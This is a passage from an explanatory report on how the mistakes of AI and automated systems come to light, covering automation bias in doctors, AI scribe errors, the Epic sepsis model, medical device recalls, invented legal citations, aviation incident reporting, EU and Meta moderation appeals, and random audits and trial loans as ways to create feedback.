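Even well-trained doctors can be misled by a tool's mistakes. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the diagnoses for three of the six patients.

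Three reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each one. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

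The trial was small, and few real tools are wrong about half of their patients. A larger experiment with lung tissue samples suggests that doctors often miss a tool's errors because they would have misdiagnosed the same cases without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings in which pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue, saw an AI model's diagnosis. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the model's help. In the other 12, the model had changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one.

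Pathologists in another experiment were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first impression, whether or not the suggestions were right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7% of cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the design of the tool and who is held accountable.

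Automation bias may therefore be a smaller obstacle to feedback than errors that the tool and the expert share. A pathologist who would have made the same mistake as the model has no reason to report it. In the lung experiment, nearly four out of five of the model's errors matched the pathologist's final diagnosis, so nobody would have reported them.

Warnings can help professionals catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss. In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, 72 doctors received advice from a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests, and a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to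 13.9). The light would probably stay green if all the models made the same mistake.

### What doctors report about AI scribes

AI scribes should be among the easiest tools to check, because the doctor was in the room and has to read and sign the note that the scribe drafts. At one large US hospital system, doctors could also use the scribe's app to type a comment about any note.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors left written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comments, and one doctor wrote 151, almost a third.

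The comments were still useful. After the researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, the largest remaining group was 72 comments about medication errors, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Others described illnesses that the scribe had invented. The second-largest group was about sleep medicine, but it seems to reflect a single sleep specialist who commented a lot, so the scribe may have been no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

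In August 2026, an audit by Fox, Markham and colleagues, *One note in three*, looked directly for errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes had produced from 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, then two models tried to refute each important one, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%).

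Some of the errors were serious. One patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could have led a doctor to withhold it during a heart attack. Two of the products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. Where one patient's name was inaudible, the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

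The share of faulty notes depended heavily on what counted as an error. The researchers had a sample of 115 notes judged by several standards:

| Reviewer and instruction | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to reject any finding it could reasonably refute | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, with the same instruction | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 27.8% |
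| Claude Opus 5, told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

Two clinicians checked 33 of the suspected errors that had passed the models' review and agreed that 32 were real. They also checked 13 that the models had rejected and judged all of them real. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept suspected errors they are asked to check. The audit had no doctor-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether AI scribes make more mistakes than doctors do when writing their own notes.

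### Why the two figures don't give a reporting rate

It is tempting to divide 0.93% by 31.3% and conclude that doctors report about 3% of faulty notes. That would be wrong for several reasons:

- The comments came from real appointments at one hospital system. The audit used different consultations, and none of its scribes had access to a patient's records, which would have prevented some errors. Without the invented identities and dates, its figure falls to 24.8%.
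- A comment isn't always a report of an error. Some were praise or requests for new features.
- The audit's figure could be anything from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The supposed reporting rate would then be anything from 3.3% to 1%.
- An average says little about doctors who behave so differently. Most of them never commented at all, and one did so 151 times.

A true reporting rate would require someone to audit a random sample of the same notes that the doctors could have commented on.

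Doctors seem to mention many more problems when asked. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors who had volunteered to try an AI scribe in 2024 agreed to rate some of its draft notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that they rated 356 drafts and found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. About a third of the drafts had some kind of problem, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

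The questionnaire took a median of 38 seconds. Even so, most of the doctors rated fewer drafts than the 20 requested, despite repeated reminders.

### Corrections that nobody hears about

When doctors find an error in an AI scribe's draft, the easiest thing to do is fix it and sign the note. This protects the patient, but the developer doesn't hear about the error, and the next doctor gets a draft with the same kind of mistake. Suppose each of 470 doctors deletes an invented medication twice a year. The scribe has made this error 940 times in a year, but each doctor has seen it only twice and has no reason to suspect a pattern.

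Dai and colleagues point out that a lack of comments doesn't mean a lack of safety concerns. Software can still detect doctors' corrections by comparing the draft with the signed note. At Davis, the vendor did this for 960 notes and found that doctors had changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched.

Edit rates are hard to interpret without reading the changes. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. The difference probably has more to do with their writing preferences than with the AI scribe's accuracy. An unedited note may have been perfect, or the doctor may not have read it.

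Doctors also miss errors when they do read the output. In a simulation in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and missed on average two thirds of the faulty ones. Omissions may be the hardest to spot because, as *For the record* (2026) notes, the reader has to recognise that something is absent. But checking can work very well for some kinds of mistake. The same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

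Engineers can fix the cause of an error when comments about it reach them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 comments that the company Canvas Medical received about its scribe over three months. One doctor wrote that the scribe had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The engineers traced such mix-ups to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and changed the speech-recognition software, and complaints of this kind fell sharply.

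Over the same period, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. The company takes this as a sign that its scribe improved. It may have, but the share would also have fallen if frustrated doctors had stopped commenting.

### The Epic sepsis model

Doctors can overlook a tool's errors more easily when the tool fails to raise an alarm. Epic, a leading US supplier of hospital records software, made a sepsis warning system that missed two thirds of cases, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

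*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Only 12% of the patients for whom it raised an alert had sepsis.

Doctors and nurses must have noticed the false alarms, which made up seven of every eight alerts. But hospital alarms are often false, and a cautious hospital might accept many false ones to save one life. The missed cases were worse and harder to see. A doctor who diagnosed sepsis without an alert had no particular reason to think about the software, and would have needed records from hundreds of patients to learn how often it missed cases.

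Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it changed the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) tested Epic's earlier model on more than 77,000 hospital stays, also at Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When those predictions also had to come before doctors began to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did no better than guessing.

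The model had apparently picked up the doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. A doctor who already suspected sepsis would have taken an alert as confirmation. This is close to what Hogarth called a wicked environment, because the tool seemed most reliable when it was least useful. As with the health-risk score that predicted cost, finding the fault took researchers with access to the full records.

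### Reports and recalls of AI devices

In the US, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain medical device failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Individual doctors can report them voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which the FDA set up with equipment like hip implants in mind.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be linked to AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of them (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose meter that works with a phone app. Both give results that somebody can check with another test, which may be one reason people reported their errors. The manufacturers may also have been unusually conscientious about reporting.

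Many of the reports lack basic facts:

| Missing information | Reports about AI devices | Reports about devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location matters more for AI than for most equipment, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly on another hospital's patients. The categories also fit AI poorly, because a report has to describe a malfunction, an injury or a death, which leaves no obvious place for a model that has slowly become less accurate or that works worse for one ethnic group. Two of the 943 reports were classed as deaths, but according to their text, the device was not involved in either.

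*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes difficulty finding the relevant reports, because regulators' device codes don't identify AI.

Recalls are another sign of faults in AI tools. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation. The median doesn't measure how long faults went undetected, because nobody recorded when each one first appeared, and it excludes faults that nobody has found.

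For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no matching report in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. The companies may have found these faults through their own tests or from customers who contacted them directly. Some reports may also exist under a different product name. Either way, someone who watched only the public databases would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

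The reports that did exist were informative. Manufacturers recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both databases. The most common problem among recalled devices, which affected 12 devices, concerned how people used them rather than the software itself.

Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Hardware gives a product more ways to break, but a broken part is also easier to notice than a wrong prediction, so the low recall rate for software-only products is weak evidence that they work.

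AI scribes may not appear in these databases. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device. The regulator's reasoning depends on the clinician's review, but nobody has measured how many of a scribe's errors that review catches.

### Invented citations

Lawyers get much better feedback on one kind of AI error, invented court decisions, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the decision and find nothing. The opposing lawyer is paid to check citations, wants to win, and can tell the judge about a fake one.

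In the first widely reported case of a lawyer citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, the opposing lawyers reported the problem about two weeks later. A lawyer for the plaintiff in a New York suit against the airline Avianca filed the document on 1 March 2023. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the decisions. In June the judge fined the lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000.

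The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions from around the world that deal with invented citations and similar AI errors. It had more than 500 entries by late 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total by December 2026 is probably well over a thousand. Many entries involve self-represented litigants rather than lawyers.

Even this count is a minimum, because Charlotin lists a case only if a court has commented on the problem. An opponent may notice a false citation and let the lawyer quietly withdraw it. Sometimes nobody checks the citations. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions, and the mistake was discovered only when an appeals court reviewed the order in 2025.

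Other legal errors are much harder to catch. A language model may cite a real decision that doesn't support the argument, and the opponent has to read the decision and argue about what it means. A contract that a model drafted badly may cause no trouble for years and may never come before a judge. The long list of invented citations reflects both how common they are and how easy they are to find.

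Quick detection hasn't stopped the problem. Each fine directly affects only one lawyer or firm, and the US alone has more than a million lawyers. But because courts publish their decisions, other lawyers and the companies that make the tools do learn of these cases, whereas a doctor's correction to a draft note isn't seen by other doctors or the company that made the tool.

### What aviation's confidential reports add

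Airlines once had a similar problem with errors that stayed private. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the warning.

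Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report such incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the reports don't go to the regulator that can punish the people who write them. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the person who wrote it for details, and then remove the names. They send out warnings when they see a danger that others should know about.

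People who report also get some protection from penalties. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or the loss of a licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. NASA has received more than two million reports.

Comments that doctors enter in an AI scribe's app go to the hospital or the vendor, and neither has to share them with other hospitals. A doctor gains nothing personally by writing one, and might worry about admitting that a false note nearly went into a patient's record. By contrast, doctors complained quickly about Medicare's AI-assisted denials, which cost them money.

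The aviation system also collects near misses, like the United crew's, which would not appear in accident records. A scribe error that a doctor corrects in time is the same kind of near miss.

NASA warns that the reports it receives can't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to send them. People also can't report what they haven't noticed. The United crew knew afterwards how close they had come to the mountain, but a doctor who signs a note without seeing that an allergy is missing won't know to report it.

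## What do appeals reveal about automated content moderation?

Social media users in the EU alone challenge almost 7 million moderation decisions a month, whereas doctors seldom tell the maker of an AI scribe about its mistakes. Those appeals mostly concern mistakes that users can see. They reveal much less about harmful posts that stay up, and almost nothing about posts that a platform hides without telling the users who posted them.

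### How the software decides

Moderation software usually scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform removes posts that score above a threshold, leaves up those with low scores, and may send the ones in between to a reviewer or show them to fewer people. Increasingly, the reviewer is also a program. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that by June language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests.

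The score at which a platform starts removing posts affects which mistakes it makes. In this invented example, 10,000 out of a million posts break a rule:

| The platform removes posts that score | Rule-breaking posts removed | Allowed posts removed | Rule-breaking posts left up | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 5,400 | 600 | 4,600 | 90% |
| Above 70 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 80% |

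The software is the same in both rows. A platform that wants fewer complaints about censorship can raise the threshold from 70 to 90. A larger share of its removals will then be correct, but it will leave up more than twice as many posts that break its rules.

Users whose content is removed can also lose their accounts. Meta responds to many violations with a strike, which lasts a year, and disables accounts that get too many. One very serious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, can be enough. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation, describes these rules in its decision *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

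### Who can see each mistake

Someone whose post is removed normally gets a notice, knows what the post contained and has a reason to complain. A hateful post that stays up gets reported only if someone who objects to it sees it. In a private group whose members agree with the post, probably nobody will report it.

Even the target of a threat may struggle to get it removed. In the Oversight Board's case, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. She complained to Meta employees she knew, but the company identified the threats only after those employees raised the matter a second time.

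Reduced visibility, often called shadow banning, may go unnoticed because the author still sees the post in its usual place and readers who aren't shown it don't know it exists. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) lists four forms: the post is visible only to its author, left out of search results, left out of search suggestions, or shown to fewer people by the ranking software.

Users who suspect a shadow ban have to guess. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of these users had relied on a drop in engagement and 42% had looked for their posts from a second account. A drop in engagement is weak evidence, because the post may have interested fewer people. Checking from a second account can reveal that a post has vanished, but not that the platform is showing it to half as many people.

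The platform may not notice wrongly hidden posts either. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which hiding offensive content changed what people saw but not how they behaved. If hiding harmless posts by mistake also leaves behaviour unchanged, the platform could not detect the mistakes from its usage figures.

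### 165 million appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users contest decisions about their posts and accounts, including decisions to reduce their visibility. In two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

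In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own rules rather than the law. A successful appeal therefore usually shows that a platform misapplied its rule, not that the rule was bad.

Reversal rates differ so much between platforms that they can't be measuring accuracy alone. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that in the second half of 2025 the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions users complained about, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes or be less willing to admit them. It also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded, which might deter people with valid complaints.

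The overall reversal rate in Maynard's data was 39.1%, excluding Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. If none of those complaints led to a reversal, the rate would be 28%.

### What an independent reviewer found

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, but few do. Maynard counted about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The centre's staff check whether a platform followed its own rules. Platforms must engage with the centre's rulings in good faith but don't have to obey them.

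Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, taking 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report*. In 72% of them, the platform had not sent the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. When the centre saw the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions made after seeing the content | Platform's decision overturned |
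|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post the platform left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Like the overturn rates for insurance denials, these percentages describe only disputed decisions. Even among those, the platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% to 88% of cases, depending on what the missing posts contained. In Maynard's data, platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that independent bodies decided, but default rulings probably explain much of that figure too.

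The 63% figure for posts left up also depends on who complained. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre sided with them in 68% of those cases. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its cases. Most involved hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed. Complaints from groups like digiQ can reveal poor moderation in a small language that would not show up in an average across all languages.

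### Suspended accounts

Appeals reveal least about account suspensions, which probably do users the most harm. Oversight Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for good reason, but that many users get no explanation and often can't appeal.

When somebody disputes a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms say they can't find it, and others send the description from the user's profile, which is little help. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases.

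The centre therefore decided less than 3% of eligible suspension disputes on the evidence. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those, but the rate for suspensions in general may be higher, because platforms may find it easiest to document the bans that were clearly right. The centre also can't consider disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, and both come up often in complaints about mistaken bans.

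### The bans of 2025

In 2025 many people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. TechIssuesToday dates the start of the wave to late May. *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (Muffett, 2025), a repost of a BBC report, describes a man in Aberdeen whom Instagram suspended on 4 June. He appealed that day, and Meta made the ban permanent. He then found a Reddit thread full of people with the same problem. The BBC asked Meta about his case on 3 July, and he had his account back within hours.

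The pattern was therefore public within about six weeks. In June, Meta acknowledged that it had mistakenly banned some Facebook groups but denied any wider problem. That summer, more than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans and over 36,000 signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

Meta didn't tell the people in these cases which post it thought had broken the rules, so they couldn't explain why the post was innocent. One of them, a former teacher in London, spent a month appealing. Meta restored his account at the end of July and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him.

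Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the bans were mistakes. In July the company announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. If 1% of those removals were wrong, Meta removed 6,350 accounts by mistake. Meta also changed its rules during the wave of bans. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that from 18 July the company could disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content. Some users banned after that date may therefore have forgotten the like or save that led to the ban.

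On 20 January 2026, almost eight months after the wave began, the Oversight Board selected its first case about an account ban, according to its *Public Comments Portal* (2026). More than 750 people sent comments, and many said that Meta had accused them of child exploitation without cause. But the case, which Meta had chosen, concerned the man who threatened the journalist, and the Board found his ban justified. The Board still cannot hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

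By July 2026 the petition had more than 60,000 signatures, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes further unexplained bans that October, often of queer and progressive accounts.

### Customers, politicians and regulators

Market pressure does little for people a platform bans by mistake. They can't threaten to leave, and other users stay because their friends and customers are there. Advertisers can leave, but they are more likely to notice a hateful post beside their advert than to notice that a harmless one is missing. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech, yet its revenue grew that quarter.

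The incentives are worse for scam adverts, because the scammer is the paying customer. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of such adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission also accuses Meta of failing to give users adequate tools to report them, though Meta can still contest this finding.

Politicians and political movements get much faster results. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, during a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was restricting his reach. Five days later, the court ordered equal treatment of the candidates, Wallace reports.

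Few ordinary users would have had the evidence available in Lula's case. His campaign could compare his account with that of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and journalists had leaks from inside Meta. *Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula* (Dias, 2026) describes internal records of comments that didn't appear and of a profile missing from search results, a problem that persisted after Meta should have fixed it.

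The leaks support the claim that Lula's account had problems, but not necessarily the claim that Meta favoured his opponent. Meta blamed technical errors, and Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had been treated unfairly too. Prosecutors doubted Meta's explanation because the errors differed between the candidates.

Some politicians also demand that platforms remove more hate speech, while others demand that they stop censoring people. A platform can satisfy one side by changing the score at which it removes posts, but it will then make more of the mistakes that anger the other side.

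Regulators are slower, but they can improve the appeals process for everyone. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not give reasons for an appeal or attach evidence. Without reasons, the company learns only that somebody objects. Meta has now promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, and the Commission made the promise binding on 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to comply, so the improvement may come almost three years after the proceedings began.

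### Meta's own checks

A platform can also check decisions that nobody disputed. Meta publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. That amounts to at least 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

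These figures, unlike Appeals Centre Europe's 52% overturn rate, include removals that nobody contested. But Meta decides what counts as correct, and the figures cover posts, not accounts. In August 2025, during the wave of bans, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had cut its enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%.

Meta estimates how much harmful material it misses by having reviewers label samples of content. These estimates depend partly on the reviewers. When Meta changed the reviewers' training in 2025, the measured amount of nudity and violent content rose, and the company attributed the increase largely to the new labelling.

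Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help with these measurements too, which could hide any mistakes that the checking and moderating models share. The same report disclosed in March 2026 that a bug had briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025. Meta must have learned of the bug earlier, but the public had to wait at least 11 weeks to find out.

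### Does a reversal change the software?

A reversal helps other users only if the platform also corrects the cause of the mistake. Neither the European Commission's totals nor Appeals Centre Europe's report shows how often that happens.

The individual cases are discouraging. In the London teacher's case, Meta apparently reversed its decision without fixing what had led to it. Constantin also describes an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again within days and then restored a second time, though the second ban was for copyright and so may have had a different cause.

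Platforms often don't carry out the independent rulings. Appeals Centre Europe sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' hate speech cases, and it knows of only a handful they have implemented. After a Champions League match in March 2026, another group disputed hundreds of racist comments on Instagram. The centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the comments stayed up. A platform that doesn't remove a comment after such a ruling is unlikely to have updated its software to catch similar ones.

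Engineers could use reversals as training examples by labelling each restored post as allowed. But these examples would have the selective-labels problem, because they would include few posts that the software had hidden without telling the user. If a language model also decided the appeals, some of the labels would repeat the original mistake. Language models may be easier to correct, since staff can rewrite their instructions without collecting thousands of new examples.

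Meta argues that automation is reducing mistakes. It says its new models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. It attributes the five bans The New York Times asked about in July 2026 to its older tools. It also points to the Oversight Board, whose recommendations can change a rule for everyone. Meta has committed to implementing, or at least exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the 326 recommendations it has answered.

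It is less clear who now decides appeals against account bans. Constantin reports that Meta planned to give AI more power over them, but MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* quotes the company as saying that people would remain in charge of the most important decisions, including "appeals of account disablement". Human reviewers can also uphold mistaken bans. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the London teacher's case in June 2025 and upheld the ban, weeks before Meta told him he had done nothing wrong.

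## How can feedback be created where none arises?

Operators and regulators can look for failures instead of waiting for complaints. They can check or change decisions at random, pool reports from many people, or submit test cases with known answers. Meta, for example, checks a sample of its own decisions and finds some wrongful removals of content that nobody appealed.

### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers check randomly chosen cases, whether or not anyone complained. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* cases include at least one wrong decision is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%, reviewers must check about 3 ÷ *p* cases.

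| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers are the same whether a system makes a million decisions or a billion. Suppose again that a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong. An office that only counted complaints would need nearly 14 years to notice. Two reviewers who each checked 50 random cases a day would probably find a wrong decision within a month. At ten minutes a case, the checks would fill each reviewer's working day.

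One wrong decision shows that a fault exists but not how common it is. Reviewers need around 1,500 cases to estimate an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point.

Reviewers also have to recognise an error when they see it. If they catch only half of the errors, they need to check twice as many cases to find the same number. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

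Reviewers can check far fewer cases if they have a hint about where to look. Suppose a system gets half of its decisions wrong for 1% of people and makes no other mistakes. Reviewers who sample at random from everyone need about 600 cases to be 95% sure of seeing an error, but they need only five if they know which group to check.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious, which can teach them the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends picking claims at random but weighting the odds by suspicion, so that a claim with a suspicion score of 0.4 is four times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.1. The insurer knows these odds, so it can correct for them when it estimates how common fraud is. Denmark's benefits agency could use the same method to find out whether its "Model Abroad" does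 better than chance.

Some public programmes already audit at random. In SNAP, the US food-aid programme, states must regularly check samples of people who received benefits and of people they refused or cut off. These checks cover decisions whether or not software had a part in them.

An audit can settle a case only if the file contains enough information to determine the right answer. Experts could identify which of 250 Medicare denials were wrong by comparing the requests with the coverage rules, but they can't tell from a refused loan application whether the applicant would have repaid.

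### Trial approvals

An operator can estimate how many of the people it refuses are bad risks by approving a small random share of them. It can learn a lot from even a few approvals. The invented tool refused 300 of 1,000 people, and its records were consistent with either 30 or 270 of those refused being bad risks. If the operator had approved 20 of the 300 at random, about 2 would have turned out badly if there were 30 bad risks, and about 18 if there were 270.

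Trial approvals can also correct a model that rejects everyone in a group. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose first records contained no repaid loans to members of a group that made up 15% of applicants. The lender retrained its model 12 times and never approved anyone from the group, although a model without this gap in its data approved 59% of the group's applicants.

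The simulated lender would not have noticed that its model, which had an AUC of 0.80 among the people it approved, had an AUC of only 0.67 among all applicants. When the lender also approved 1% of the applicants it would otherwise have refused in each round, the AUC among all applicants rose to 0.74, and 15% of the group got loans.

Random trial loans produce feedback about small groups slowly. If a group makes up 1% of refused applicants and the lender approves 1% of refusals at random, only one refusal in 10,000 leads to a trial loan for someone in the group. A lender that refuses 10,000 people a month would need two and a half years to see how 30 members of the group repay.

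*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a trial at a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict with new customers. Between September and November 2004, loan officers sorted the applicants they had turned down into 705 clearly bad risks and 787 marginal ones. Software then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve. Of the 172 who got a loan this way, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary new borrowers. The loans seem to have been profitable, though less so than ordinary ones.

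However, the officers followed the instruction to approve in only 53% of cases. Their bonuses depended partly on repayment, so they probably chose the safer-looking applicants, and those they rejected might have repaid less often. To learn the repayment rate of all its marginal applicants, a lender would have to take the final decision away from its staff.

Approving loans at random can be expensive. Under Kozodoi and colleagues' assumptions about loan size and losses, the extra defaults among Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved loans would have cost about $59 per loan, or $117,000 in all. That might be reasonable for a large lender, since they estimate that using a better measure of a model's accuracy to set the approval rate could raise profits by about 8%.

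Published examples are rare. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila that approved marginal applicants with a preset probability. Kozodoi and colleagues name only three earlier papers on estimating refused applicants' repayment that had data like theirs. Lenders may run more trials than they publish.

### The ethics of approving people at random

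*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the basic objection that the operator risks one person's well-being so that later people might benefit. It adds that, in early theoretical work, the burden sometimes fell unfairly on one part of the population.

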